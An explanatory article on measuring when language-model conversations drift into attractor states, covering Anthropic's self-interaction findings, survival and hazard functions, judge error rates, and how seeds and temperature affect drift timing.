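# Measuring when language model conversations drift: variation across seeds, temperatures and conversation partners

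## What is drift timing, and what has been observed?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Over a long conversation, the way it writes often changes. A model that starts as a courteous assistant may, dozens of messages later, be writing devotional verse, repeating a farewell, or answering with a single emoji. Drift timing covers when the change begins, how much that point varies between runs of the same set-up, and which features of the set-up make it earlier or later.

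Much of the evidence comes from conversations without a human participant. An experimenter starts two instances of a model, which are running copies that share no memory, and gives them an opening prompt. This is an instruction or first message, and it can be as bare as "You have complete freedom". One instance writes a message, and the software passes it to the other as if a user had typed it, then returns the reply the same way. This continues until the conversation reaches the horizon, *H*, the maximum number of turns the experimenter allows. A dialogue in which both sides are the same model is called a self-interaction. More generally, the other side is called the partner, which may be the same model, another model, or a simulated or real user.

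A turn is one message from one side. An exchange is a message and its reply, so a conversation of 30 turns contains 15 exchanges. If researchers count exchanges but call them turns, they will report every event at half its actual turn number.

Two runs of one set-up rarely produce the same conversation. At each step the model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software draws the next token at random with probability

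$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the token with the highest score, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly. The seed is the number that starts the random draws, and a result "across seeds" is a result over repeated runs of one set-up. One different word in an early message alters the text that every later message responds to, so two runs with the same opening prompt can end in different places, or in the same place at different turns.

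Drift is a lasting change in a model's behaviour over a conversation, measured against a stated baseline such as the model's own first few messages. One joke in a serious discussion does not count. An attractor state is a narrower concept. It is a pattern of content or style that many of a model's conversations settle into from different starting points. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points. A conversation converges when it reaches such a pattern, as judged by a stated criterion. Conversations can drift without converging, for instance if each run changes in a different way.

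### What Anthropic observed

The best-known description of such a state is in section 5.5 of the system card for Claude Opus 4, a long document of test results that Anthropic, the model's developer, published in May 2025. The researchers connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them minimal prompts of the "complete freedom" kind. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic writing. By turn 30, most of the conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji, or messages containing only blank space. In the transcript Anthropic presents as representative, the instances begin by proposing to compare their experiences as AI models and end by exchanging "Namaste" and stage directions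 indicating silence. Anthropic named this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it emerged without intentional training.

The progression contains at least two events. Anthropic reported that 90 to 100% of conversations turned to consciousness, but gave no figure for those that reached spiritual themes, saying only "most". A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, merges the two events and puts the share of conversations that reach the bliss state at about 100%, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

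It is hard to tell how much more, because that depends on what counts as bliss. Anthropic also published word and emoji counts from 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. The word "eternal" occurs in 99.5% of the transcripts, about 54 times in each on average. The most widespread emoji, a dizzy star, occurs in 65.5%, the folded hands in 42.5% and the om symbol in 32%. Using "eternal" as the marker of bliss would therefore give a rate about three times as high as using the om symbol.

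The same counts show how badly an average can represent a set of conversations. The spiral emoji has a mean of 15.0 uses per transcript across 200 transcripts, but 13.6 of that 15.0 comes from a single transcript containing 2,725 spirals. Five transcripts in six contain none, so the mean is poor evidence that the model uses the emoji habitually.

Eleven months later Anthropic published a broader comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to a limited set of partner organisations, covers it in section 7.6. The researchers ran 200 self-interactions for each of a series of Claude models, again with 30 turns. The opening prompts were different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". (Anthropic calls this the "seed instruction", which has nothing to do with the random seed.)

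Topics differed sharply between models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation as Opus 4, but in fewer than 5% for the later Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the conversations of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, were mainly about the conversation itself. The most common topic for Opus 4.6 was the performative side of the exchange (46%), and for Mythos Preview it was uncertainty, above all about its own experience (50%).

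The endings also changed. Anthropic found the spiritual bliss pattern in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Conversations instead ended in exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of the time with Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in coherent but repetitive talk about their failure to end. In one excerpt, the two instances discuss whether their uncertainty is sincere or performed, write a sonnet together, and exchange goodbyes. One then writes that it will let the next symbol be the last word, the other agrees in several sentences, and a turtle emoji follows.

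With 200 conversations per model, chance can move a share near 55% by about seven points in either direction, if the conversations are independent. The fall from 32% to zero is far too large to be due to chance, although any one model with zero out of 200 could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The nine-point difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could be due to chance.

The 32% for Opus 4.1 isn't comparable with the "most" for Opus 4, because the models differ and Anthropic described the bliss state more narrowly in 2026, as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Exchanges of blank space were part of the bliss state in 2025 but a separate end state in 2026. A conversation that was about cosmic unity at turn 20 and had gone silent by turn 30 could therefore be classified differently in the two documents.

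It is largely unknown whether newer models behave the same way. Four later Anthropic cards from 2026 list no section on self-interaction in their contents: those for Claude Opus 4.8 (May); Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June); Claude Opus 5 (July); and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September). All four still have long chapters on model welfare, the heading under which the Opus 4 experiment first appeared.

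### The missing turn numbers

Nearly all of these results give the percentage of conversations that were in a given state at the end. Drift timing also requires the number of turns it took to reach that state. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described two copies of Claude that converge "after a sufficient number of turns". Anthropic has not published that number in either of the two accounts for self-interactions that run to the horizon. In the Mythos Preview card, the company writes that it analysed how long substantive engagement lasted before it degraded into repetition or noise, but the results that follow concern topics, endings and emoji. The closest to a duration is a remark that when two instances invent a small task for themselves at the start, the structure fades "within a few turns". Anthropic also does not state the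 temperature, or whether 30 turns means 30 messages in total or 30 from each instance.

A few turn counts exist for other set-ups. Instances of Opus 4 that could end their conversation did so after about 7 turns. In audits where Opus 4 had a task or role, about 13% of interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns.

The most detailed timeline comes from an experiment in section 7.8 of the Mythos Preview card, in which a user repeatedly sends the word "hi". For roughly seven turns, the model expresses confusion and comments on the pattern. It then starts a diversion, such as a serial story or a newsletter, and escalates it over 50 to 100 turns, often towards a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrink to one or two emoji or just "hi". The model counts the user's messages in its stories, so a turn here is probably one user message and one reply.

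That timeline is rough, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much it varies from run to run. Still, an experimenter who stopped these conversations at turn 30 would have found most of them in the middle of an elaborate story and could have concluded that the model settles into storytelling. They would have missed the later collapse into emoji, a state that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 commonly reached within 30 turns of self-interaction.

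### Event turn, survival function and hazard

Statisticians have standard methods for describing how long something takes to happen. They developed these largely to study deaths and machine failures, but the methods apply to conversations with little change. The basic quantity is the event turn, *T*, the first turn at which a conversation meets the chosen criterion for drift or convergence. Because tokens are sampled randomly, *T* is a random variable. It varies between runs, and in some runs the event may never happen.

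The survival function gives the probability that the event has not happened by the end of turn *t*:

$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t)$$

$S$ starts at $S(0) = 1$ and never rises. The share of conversations that have met the criterion by the horizon is $1 - S(H)$. Anthropic reports a similar quantity, the share of conversations in a state at the last turn. That share is at most $1 - S(H)$, because a conversation can enter a state and leave it again. The two are equal only if every conversation that enters the state is in it at the last turn.

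The hazard is the probability that the event happens at turn *t*, given that it has not happened before:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \geq t)$$

The hazard at a given turn covers only conversations that have not yet drifted. In a constructed example, 200 conversations are still free of drift at the start of turn 6, and 40 of them drift during that turn. The hazard at turn 6 is 40/200, or 0.2. At turn 7, only 160 conversations can still drift for the first time. If 32 of them do, the hazard is again 0.2, even though the number of new cases has fallen from 40 to 32.

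Each of the two functions determines the other. To be free of the event after turn *t*, a conversation must have been free of it after turn $t-1$ and then escape it once more, which has probability $1 - h(t)$. So $S(t) = S(t-1)\,(1 - h(t))$, and repeating the step back to the start of the conversation gives

$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr)$$

A share at turn 30 can reveal little about timing because it is calculated by multiplying per-turn probabilities, and the order of the factors does not affect the result. For example, suppose two constructed models differ only in when drift can occur. Model A has a hazard of 0.2 at each of turns 6 to 10 and zero at every other turn. Model B has its hazard of 0.2 at turns 26 to 30 instead, so both models have the same share at turn 30.

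| Turn *t* | Model A: *h(t)* | Model A: *S(t)* | Model B: *h(t)* | Model B: *S(t)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

For both models $S(30) = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so an experimenter who ran 200 conversations with each would expect about 134 per model to converge by turn 30. But half of A's conversations have converged by turn 9, while B doesn't reach half until turn 29. Among the conversations that do converge, the average event turn is 7.6 for A and 27.6 for B. A user who typically stops after a dozen messages would see the attractor state in two out of three conversations with A and never with B. A developer whose new training method had turned A into B would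 see no change in the share converged at turn 30.

The same ambiguity affects the real figures. Circular farewells ended 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations. If we assume that a conversation never stops circling once it starts, then $S(30) = 0.45$. A constant hazard of about 2.6% per turn would produce this, and so would a delayed hazard of zero for the first 20 turns and about 7.7% per turn from then on. By turn 15, a third of the conversations would be circling under the constant hazard and none under the delayed hazard. If the conversations continued to turn 60 with the same hazards, the shares would be 80% and 96% respectively.

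In Anthropic's excerpted transcript, the farewells appear under "late conversation", which slightly supports the second account, but this is only one transcript out of 200. Distinguishing the two accounts would require recording the turn at which each conversation first met the criterion, or that it had not done so by turn 30.

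## When does a conversation count as having drifted?

The event turn, the turn at which a conversation counts as having drifted, depends on the rule the experimenter applies to the transcript, so different rules can give different turns for the same conversation. The distances below are made-up examples. Each measures how much one message differs from the model's opening style, with 0 meaning no difference.

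| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The distance from the opening style first exceeds 0.25 at turn 5. That could be one odd message, since turn 6 is close to the opening style again. If the distance has to stay above 0.25 for two turns in a row, the event turn is 7. With the same two-turn requirement, the event turn is 8 for a threshold of 0.30 and 10 for a threshold of 0.40. All four answers are defensible, so two studies of the same model could differ by five turns without either having made a mistake.

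Drift and convergence also need separate rules. When instances of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, they began discussing consciousness before they moved to emoji and silence, so the event turn for drift, $T_d$, can be earlier than the one for convergence, $T_c$.

### Leaving the baseline

The most direct rule measures distance from the baseline. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used such a measure on dialogues in which one model plays a client with an assigned persona. Before the dialogue starts, they ask the client about its concerns, emotions and motivations, and they repeat the questions as the dialogue goes on. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $A_0$ is the answer before the dialogue, $A_t$ the answer at turn *t* and $E$ the embedding, the distance is

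$$D_t = 1 - \cos\bigl(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\bigr)$$

It is zero when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Luo and Laban report how this distance rises over the turns, which doesn't require an event turn. To get one, an experimenter has to add a threshold *c* and a number of turns *k* for which the distance must stay above it:

$$T_d = \min\{\,t : D_t > c,\; D_{t+1} > c,\; \dots,\; D_{t+k-1} > c\,\}$$

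The threshold should exceed the distance that random sampling produces by itself. One way to find that distance is to ask the baseline questions many times before the dialogue starts and compare the answers with each other. If 99% of those distances are below 0.2, a threshold of *c* = 0.2 should give a false alarm on about 1% of turns.

The definition requires *k* turns because drift has to last. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had to keep to a word limit while receiving conflicting requests about style. It broke the limit at turns 2 and 3, then complied again at turn 4, when the experimenters repeated the constraints. This conversation counts as drifting at turn 2 if *k* = 2, but never drifts if *k* = 3. Without the reminder, the model might have kept breaking the limit, so a study that uses reminders should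 treat them as part of the set-up and not pool those runs with others.

If only one side of a self-interaction has drifted, the distance jumps up and down from message to message and never stays above *c* for two turns, so it is safer to apply the rule to each instance separately and to say whether *k* counts that instance's messages or everyone's. Drift that starts near the end of a conversation may also go unconfirmed, because the event turn is the first turn of the run but the experimenter can only confirm it *k* − 1 turns later. With a horizon of 30 and *k* = 3, a conversation that crosses the threshold at turn 29 and stays above it has only two of the three turns it needs when it stops, and has to count as right-censored.

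### Settling into an end state

Studies of convergence often use a judge, usually another language model, to label part of the transcript. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message self-interactions with seven models. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a sliding window of 14 messages and chose one of six ordered phases. The last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", counted as the spiritual bliss state. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases.

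"The first half" is about as precise as this method allows. Suppose a conversation changes abruptly at message 20. Every window that ends between messages 20 and 32 contains both old and new material, and the judge could switch labels at any of them. A wide window makes the labels steadier, but it makes the timing of a change uncertain by up to 13 messages. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the seven models, and it may label its own style differently from that of the others.

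Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, don't use labels. They ran debates of 20 turns and took the embedding of the final response as the endpoint. In self-interactions these endpoints form clusters, and every model's nearest neighbouring cluster is farther away than the spread of its own. This is good evidence that the models are in different places by turn 20, but it doesn't show whether they had stopped moving, because the length of the debate determines where the endpoint lies. The budget allowed only 10 turns for Claude Opus 4.5, so its endpoint corresponds to the halfway point of the other models' debates.

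A test for settling has to compare one stretch of the conversation with the next. Let $m_t$ be the average embedding of the *w* messages that end at turn *t*. The conversation counts as settled when two adjacent windows differ by less than a small amount ε,

$$\lVert m_{t+w} - m_t \rVert < \varepsilon$$

and keep doing so for *k* successive values of *t*. An even *w* gives both speakers equal weight in each window.

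This rule needs no list of end states, so it can detect ones that nobody has described yet. However, it responds to any calm stretch, including the start of a conversation that never leaves its baseline, so it should only apply after $T_d$. Plateaus are harder to handle. In Anthropic's "hi" experiment, the window rule could easily have classified Mythos Preview as settled during its serial stories, before the later emoji appeared. A judge looking for the emoji would have waited, but only because someone already knew to include them in its criteria. Running both rules on the same transcripts takes little extra work, and the conversations worth reading are those on which the rules disagree.

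### What judge errors do to the event turn

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary turns as drifted, and that its errors are independent of each other. This sounds accurate enough, but a conversation of 30 turns gives it 30 chances to make a mistake. The probability of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

so about 26% of conversations that never drifted would receive an event turn. Requiring two flagged turns in a row cuts this to about 0.3%, because there are only 29 places for such a pair to start and each has a probability of $0.01^2$.

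| False flags per turn | One flag is enough | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 79% | 7% | 0.3% |

False flags also distort the results for conversations that do drift. If the true event turn is 20, a judge with a 1% error rate has a 17% chance of raising a false flag before then, which would make the recorded event turn too early. Because false flags arrive at the same rate throughout a conversation, they also make any delayed hazard look more constant than it is. The constructed model B from the previous section cannot drift before turn 26, but under the one-flag rule 22% of its conversations would appear to have drifted by turn 25.

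If the judge misses some turns, requiring several flagged turns in a row makes drift appear to start later. When the judge flags 80% of the turns after true drift, the first flag comes a quarter of a turn late on average, the first of two in a row 0.8 turns late, and the first of three in a row 1.8 turns late. Requiring two in a row is a good compromise for most purposes.

All of this assumes independent errors, but real errors tend to cluster because the feature that misled the judge is usually still there in the next message. A judge looking for spiritual language might flag an ordinary discussion of a Buddhist text from beginning to end. Suppose the judge still flags 1% of ordinary turns overall, but each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another on the next turn. About 15% of undrifted conversations now get at least one flag, fewer than before, but 7% get two in a row,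 around 25 times the figure for independent errors. In the extreme case, where the judge misreads one conversation in a hundred from start to finish and makes no other errors, 1% of conversations are false positives whatever *k* is. Requiring persistence can't remove these false positives, but a second judge with different weaknesses or a person reading the flagged transcripts might.

Luo and Laban used a language model, Qwen-max, to detect "echoing", in which one speaker takes over the other's role, and compared its judgments with those of human annotators. With their own method of presenting the dialogue history, which marks each message as coming from the speaker itself or from its partner, the judge flagged between 3% and 24% of dialogues, depending on the pair of models, while the annotators found no echoing. If these errors were spread evenly over 20 messages, a rate of 24% would correspond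 to about 1.4% per message, so the 1% assumed above is not pessimistic.

With the history presented in the ordinary way, the judge erred in the other direction, reporting less echoing than the annotators in eight of nine pairings. For DeepSeek as client and GPT-4o-mini as responder, the new method raised echoing from 4% to 7% by the judge's labels but lowered it from 12% to zero by the annotators'. Comparing two conditions is therefore safe only if the judge has similar error rates in both, and checking this requires human labels from each.

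### Judging every fifth turn

Judging all 30 turns of 200 conversations takes 6,000 judgements. Many experimenters will prefer to judge only every fifth turn, which takes 1,200. If the judge then finds no drift at turn 10 and drift at turn 15, the event turn is known only to be between 11 and 15, which statisticians call interval censoring.

The tempting shortcut is to record 15. If all five turns are equally likely, this is two turns too late on average. With checks every ten turns the same shortcut would be 4.5 turns too late, so a study with sparse checks will seem to find slower drift than one with frequent checks. The correct approach is to enter the interval as it is. The probability that the event happened after turn 10 and no later than turn 15 is

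$$\Pr(10 < T \le 15) = S(10) - S(15)$$

and standard software can find the survival function under which the observed intervals are most probable. It can't recover the detail inside them. A model that always drifts at turn 11 and another that always drifts at turn 15 produce identical data.

Sparse checks also change what persistence means. Two consecutive flagged checks now span at least six turns, and the checks miss a departure that lasts from turn 11 to turn 14.

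Unlike a doctor whose patient missed an examination, a researcher with a stored transcript can go back and judge the turns that were skipped. If a conversation is first flagged at turn 15, the researcher can then judge turns 11 to 14, which takes four more judgements. Most studies of stored dialogues can therefore avoid interval censoring. Interval censoring is harder to avoid when the measurement involves asking the model a question, because every question at every turn needs a new response.

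### Onset in long coding sessions

The closest published study of when drift begins is *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses questions to test whether a model keeps the reserved manner of an assistant. The researchers collected 57 sessions from 29 donors who had worked with Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many hours. A model asked for its favourite programming language might answer that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but answer "Python" and explain why late in a coding session.

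Asking the model this during a session would change the session, so the researchers copy the conversation up to a chosen point, ask the question in the copy, and then discard the copy. They can do this at many points without any question influencing a later answer.

A long context might also change a model's answers regardless of its content. So for each copy, the researchers build a control with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns, filled with "lorem ipsum"-style placeholder text. The same model then answers the same question after each context. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without knowing which context came before it. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session, and the researchers treat 0.30 as the threshold for drift. With simple factual questions,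 such as the product of 7 and 8, the gap was exactly zero for 21 of 22 models.

In the main comparison, which averaged over up to 12 points in one long session, the gap reached 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. To find when the gap first appears, Ding and colleagues sampled the early part of that session at eight positions between step 1 and step 1,500. A step is any message from the user or the model, and the session has about eight steps for each user turn. At each position, they asked four Claude models five questions, each in five wordings, which gave 25 responses per model after each of the two contexts. They calculated 95% intervals by bootstrap, redrawing the responses at random with replacement 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting gaps.

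The four models' curves fell into three patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at step 1 (interval 0.28 to 1.08), which the researchers call immediate onset. Sonnet 4.6 was at 0.04 at steps 1 and 5 and reached 0.68 by step 25. Haiku 4.5 started at 0.24, with an interval that includes zero, and reached 0.64 by step 5. Opus 4.1 stayed between −0.24 and 0.12 throughout and showed no onset. The onset times are interval-censored, meaning they are known only to fall between two measured steps. Sonnet 4.6, for example, could have changed at any step from 6 to 25.

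An earlier pilot shows how much such findings can depend on sample size. With 5 responses per cell instead of 25, Haiku 4.5 had an immediate onset, with a gap of 0.60 at step 1. In the larger sample, the gap was 0.24. Intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the pilot's would have been more than twice as wide, at roughly one point on either side. Elsewhere in the study, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00 late in the session with 5 responses and +0.44 in a repeat with 125, although the repeat also used a different provider.

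The table gives the first step at which each model meets the criterion. The paper prints the gap at every position, so readers can apply other criteria to the same data.

| Rule | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least 0.30 | 1 | 5 | 25 | none |
| Gap of at least 0.50 at two positions in a row | 25 | 5 | 25 | none |
| Gap of at least 0.70 | 250 | 25 | 100 | none |
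| Whole 95% interval above 0.30 | 100 | 25 | 250 | none |
| Rise of at least 0.30 above the gap at step 1 | none | 5 | 25 | none |

Sonnet 4.5 is the first model to drift under one rule and the last of the three that drift under another. Much of this change in order is noise, since each gap is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. In every row, Opus 4.1 never drifts and Haiku 4.5 drifts before Sonnet 4.6. The order of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than it looks, because they differ by 0.60 at step 5, a little under twice the standard error.

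The last row uses a different baseline, and the effect is larger than noise. Sonnet 4.5 has drifted by the first step when measured against filler, but it never drifts when measured against its own first step, because its gap rises by at most 0.24 over the next 1,500 steps. If drift means a change over the course of a conversation, the second baseline is better. The gap at step 1 shows that Sonnet 4.5 answers differently after one real message than after one meaningless message, which is useful to know but doesn't show when the model drifts.

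All 25 responses at a position also come from the same session, so the curves' intervals describe uncertainty about a model's average answer at that point in that session. They don't measure how the event turn varies between sessions and cannot be used to estimate a survival function. The session came from Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, so the other three models were continuing a conversation they had not written.

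The full set of 57 sessions doesn't provide the missing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions at ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each session, and the drift gap was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Some sessions have more than 2,000 user turns, so a lot can happen before the first checkpoint.

### When the judges disagree

Those 57 sessions were also the most serious test of the measurement. Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families score the answers. With Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the mean gap for Sonnet 5 was +0.166, which indicates drift away from the assistant's manner, but with a GPT judge it was −0.116, which indicates a shift towards it. The consensus of all five was +0.037, about 1% of the scale.

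It makes no sense to ask when a model like Sonnet 5 starts to drift until someone has established whether it drifts. This is clearer for models with large gaps. All five judge families placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both scored 250 responses from Haiku 4.5 late in the main session, and their scores gave gaps of 0.90 and 0.82.

How much a change of judge would move the onset depends on the shape of the curve. The two most extreme judges differ by 0.28, nearly as much as the threshold of 0.30. If a stricter judge lowered every point by 0.28, a curve that climbs slowly would cross the threshold much later or not at all, while one that jumps would cross at almost the same place. Most of the published curves jump. With 0.28 subtracted from every gap, Sonnet 4.5 still first crosses the threshold at step 1, Haiku 4.5 at step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 at step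 25, although Sonnet 4.5 falls back below it at step 5. The onset results would therefore probably hold under a different judge, but only if judges differ by a constant amount. The paper reports onset curves from only one judge, Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the four models being scored.

The wording of the questions matters about as much. Each question followed a short instruction to set the coding task aside, and in a separate test this instruction alone lowered Sonnet 4.5's scores by 0.26. The gap was 1.18 without the instruction, so the instruction did not create it. But a shift of 0.26 is nearly as large as the threshold of 0.30, so the threshold means little unless the wording is fixed too.

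### Fixing the rule in advance

As the table above shows, someone could choose a reasonable-looking rule that makes Sonnet 4.5 either the fastest or the slowest to drift. To prevent this, researchers should write the rule down before generating the conversations. It should specify the baseline, the measure, the threshold, the number of turns *k*, whose turns count, how often the judge checks the conversation, and what happens if a conversation returns to its baseline. Thresholds usually need some tuning on real transcripts, which should then be left out of the final comparison. Ding and colleagues preregistered much of their study in 15 documents, though none of the documents they list is specifically about the onset curves.

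The event turns may depend on the rule chosen, so the results should also include them for a few neighbouring choices, for instance three thresholds, each with *k* = 1, 2 and 3. An ordering of models that holds across all nine combinations deserves some confidence. If a model moves from first to last, the data do not determine its place. Publishing the score for every turn of every conversation also helps. If the onset study had printed only "step 1", "step 5" and "step 25", readers could not have discovered how much those numbers depend on the threshold and the baseline.

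## How much does the timing vary between runs, and what does temperature change?

Even when two studies apply the same rule, two runs of one set-up can meet it at very different turns. How different depends on the hazard, and the simplest case is a hazard that never changes. In a constructed example, *h* = 0.05 at every turn. To drift for the first time at turn *t*, a conversation has to escape *t* − 1 times and then drift:

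$$\Pr(T = t) = (1-h)^{t-1}\,h$$

Statisticians call this a geometric distribution. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{h} = 20, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{1-h}}{h} \approx 19.5$$

so the spread is almost as large as the mean. Half of the runs have drifted by turn 14. The middle 80% drift between about turn 3 and turn 45, and 21% show nothing in 30 turns, because $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$. Two runs differ by 19.5 turns on average, although they have the same model, prompt and temperature.

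One transcript therefore gives very little information about a model's timing. Suppose a conversation drifts at turn 12. If the true hazard were 0.285, only 2.5% of runs would last until turn 12, and if it were 0.0021, only 2.5% would drift by then. The 95% confidence interval for the mean event turn therefore runs from 3.5 to about 470. Comparisons between single runs are also unreliable. A second model with a hazard of 0.10 drifts twice as fast on average, but in one run of each model, the slower one drifts first 31% of the time.

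Real hazards need not be constant. The delayed hazard that would fit Mythos Preview's circular farewells (zero for 20 turns, then 7.7% per turn) gives a mean of 33 turns and a standard deviation of 12.5. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is a useful first clue to the shape of the hazard. It is close to 1 when the hazard is constant and smaller when the hazard rises during the conversation. It exceeds 1 when some runs are much more prone to drift than others, perhaps because their opening prompts differ. Calculating the ratio directly requires runs long enough for nearly all of them to drift.

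Most readers first see drift in a published transcript, and people tend to publish transcripts in which something striking happens. If a researcher runs ten conversations with the same model at *h* = 0.05, the first to drift does so at turn 2.5 on average, and the last at about turn 58. Publishing only one of these would give a misleading picture of the model. Similarly, one of the 200 Opus 4 conversations contained 2,725 spiral emoji, and a reader who saw only that one would get the wrong idea of the other 199. A published transcript is more informative if the researcher states how many runs there were and how they chose this one. Choosing at random before reading any of them is a simple method that is easy to defend.

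### Why more turns do not replace more runs

A chance choice near the start of a conversation can affect everything after it, so the turns in a long transcript shouldn't be counted as separate observations. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compares an ordinary run of a model writing out its reasoning with a run that receives a small disturbance. At first both runs select identical tokens, and the disturbance shows only in the model's internal states, where it may shrink. Once a single token differs, the two runs diverge quickly.

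Conversation can amplify small differences in a prompt even without random sampling. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single graphics processor (GPU), always took the most probable token, and confirmed that exact reruns gave identical output. They prepared 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting. The committees' preferences diverged over the rounds, and in several scenarios different versions led to different recommendations. The recommendation often depended less on the version when the agents judged without discussion.

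The same study has some evidence that differences between runs grow through the context. In committees run through a commercial service, cutting the number of earlier arguments each agent could see from 15 to 3 made the runs separate more slowly in all four scenarios tested. However, the study measured a preference among three policy options, which may shift more easily than a model's conversational style.

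Runs can also take different paths to similar endpoints. When Ko and Geiping repeated some of their self-interaction debates with three seeds, the endpoints fell in comparable regions. Other set-ups are less reproducible. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o-mini extend its own text for 30 steps and grouped the end states into clusters. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, though that figure depends on how finely the clusters are divided. When Kaplanski inserted foreign text into the loops, up to 67% ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twin. Without repeated runs of the control condition, one would wrongly attribute all of those differences to the inserted text.

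The cost of counting turns as observations is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher measures some feature of the dialogue *m* times in each of *r* runs, and a share ρ of the total variance σ² lies between runs. If measurements within a run are otherwise unrelated, the variance of the overall average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{r} + \frac{1-\rho}{rm}\right)$$

With three runs, 20 measurements in each and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.175σ², about what six independent measurements would give. Treating all 60 measurements as independent makes the error bars about three times too narrow. Longer conversations shrink only the second term, which is already small. The problem is more obvious for the event turn, because each conversation has at most one, however long it is.

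### What temperature does to the next token

Because the temperature τ divides every token's score, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/\tau}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every gap. In the constructed example below, a model can begin its next message with one of three words, with scores of 3, 2 and 0.

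| Temperature | "Yes" (score 3) | "But" (score 2) | "Namaste" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 73.3% | 24.1% | 2.6% |
| 1.2 | 65.9% | 28.7% | 5.4% |
| 2.0 | 54.7% | 33.2% | 12.2% |

The formula alone can't be used to predict whether a higher temperature will make drift happen earlier or later, because that depends on whether the route into the attractor state begins with a likely or an unlikely token. Suppose the conversation drifts as soon as one message begins with an unlikely token, "Namaste", and the scores stay the same until then. The mean event turn would be about 38 at a temperature of 0.9 and about 8 at 2.0. If agreement causes the drift instead, because each "Yes" makes the next one more likely, a higher temperature should delay the drift by producing more objections.

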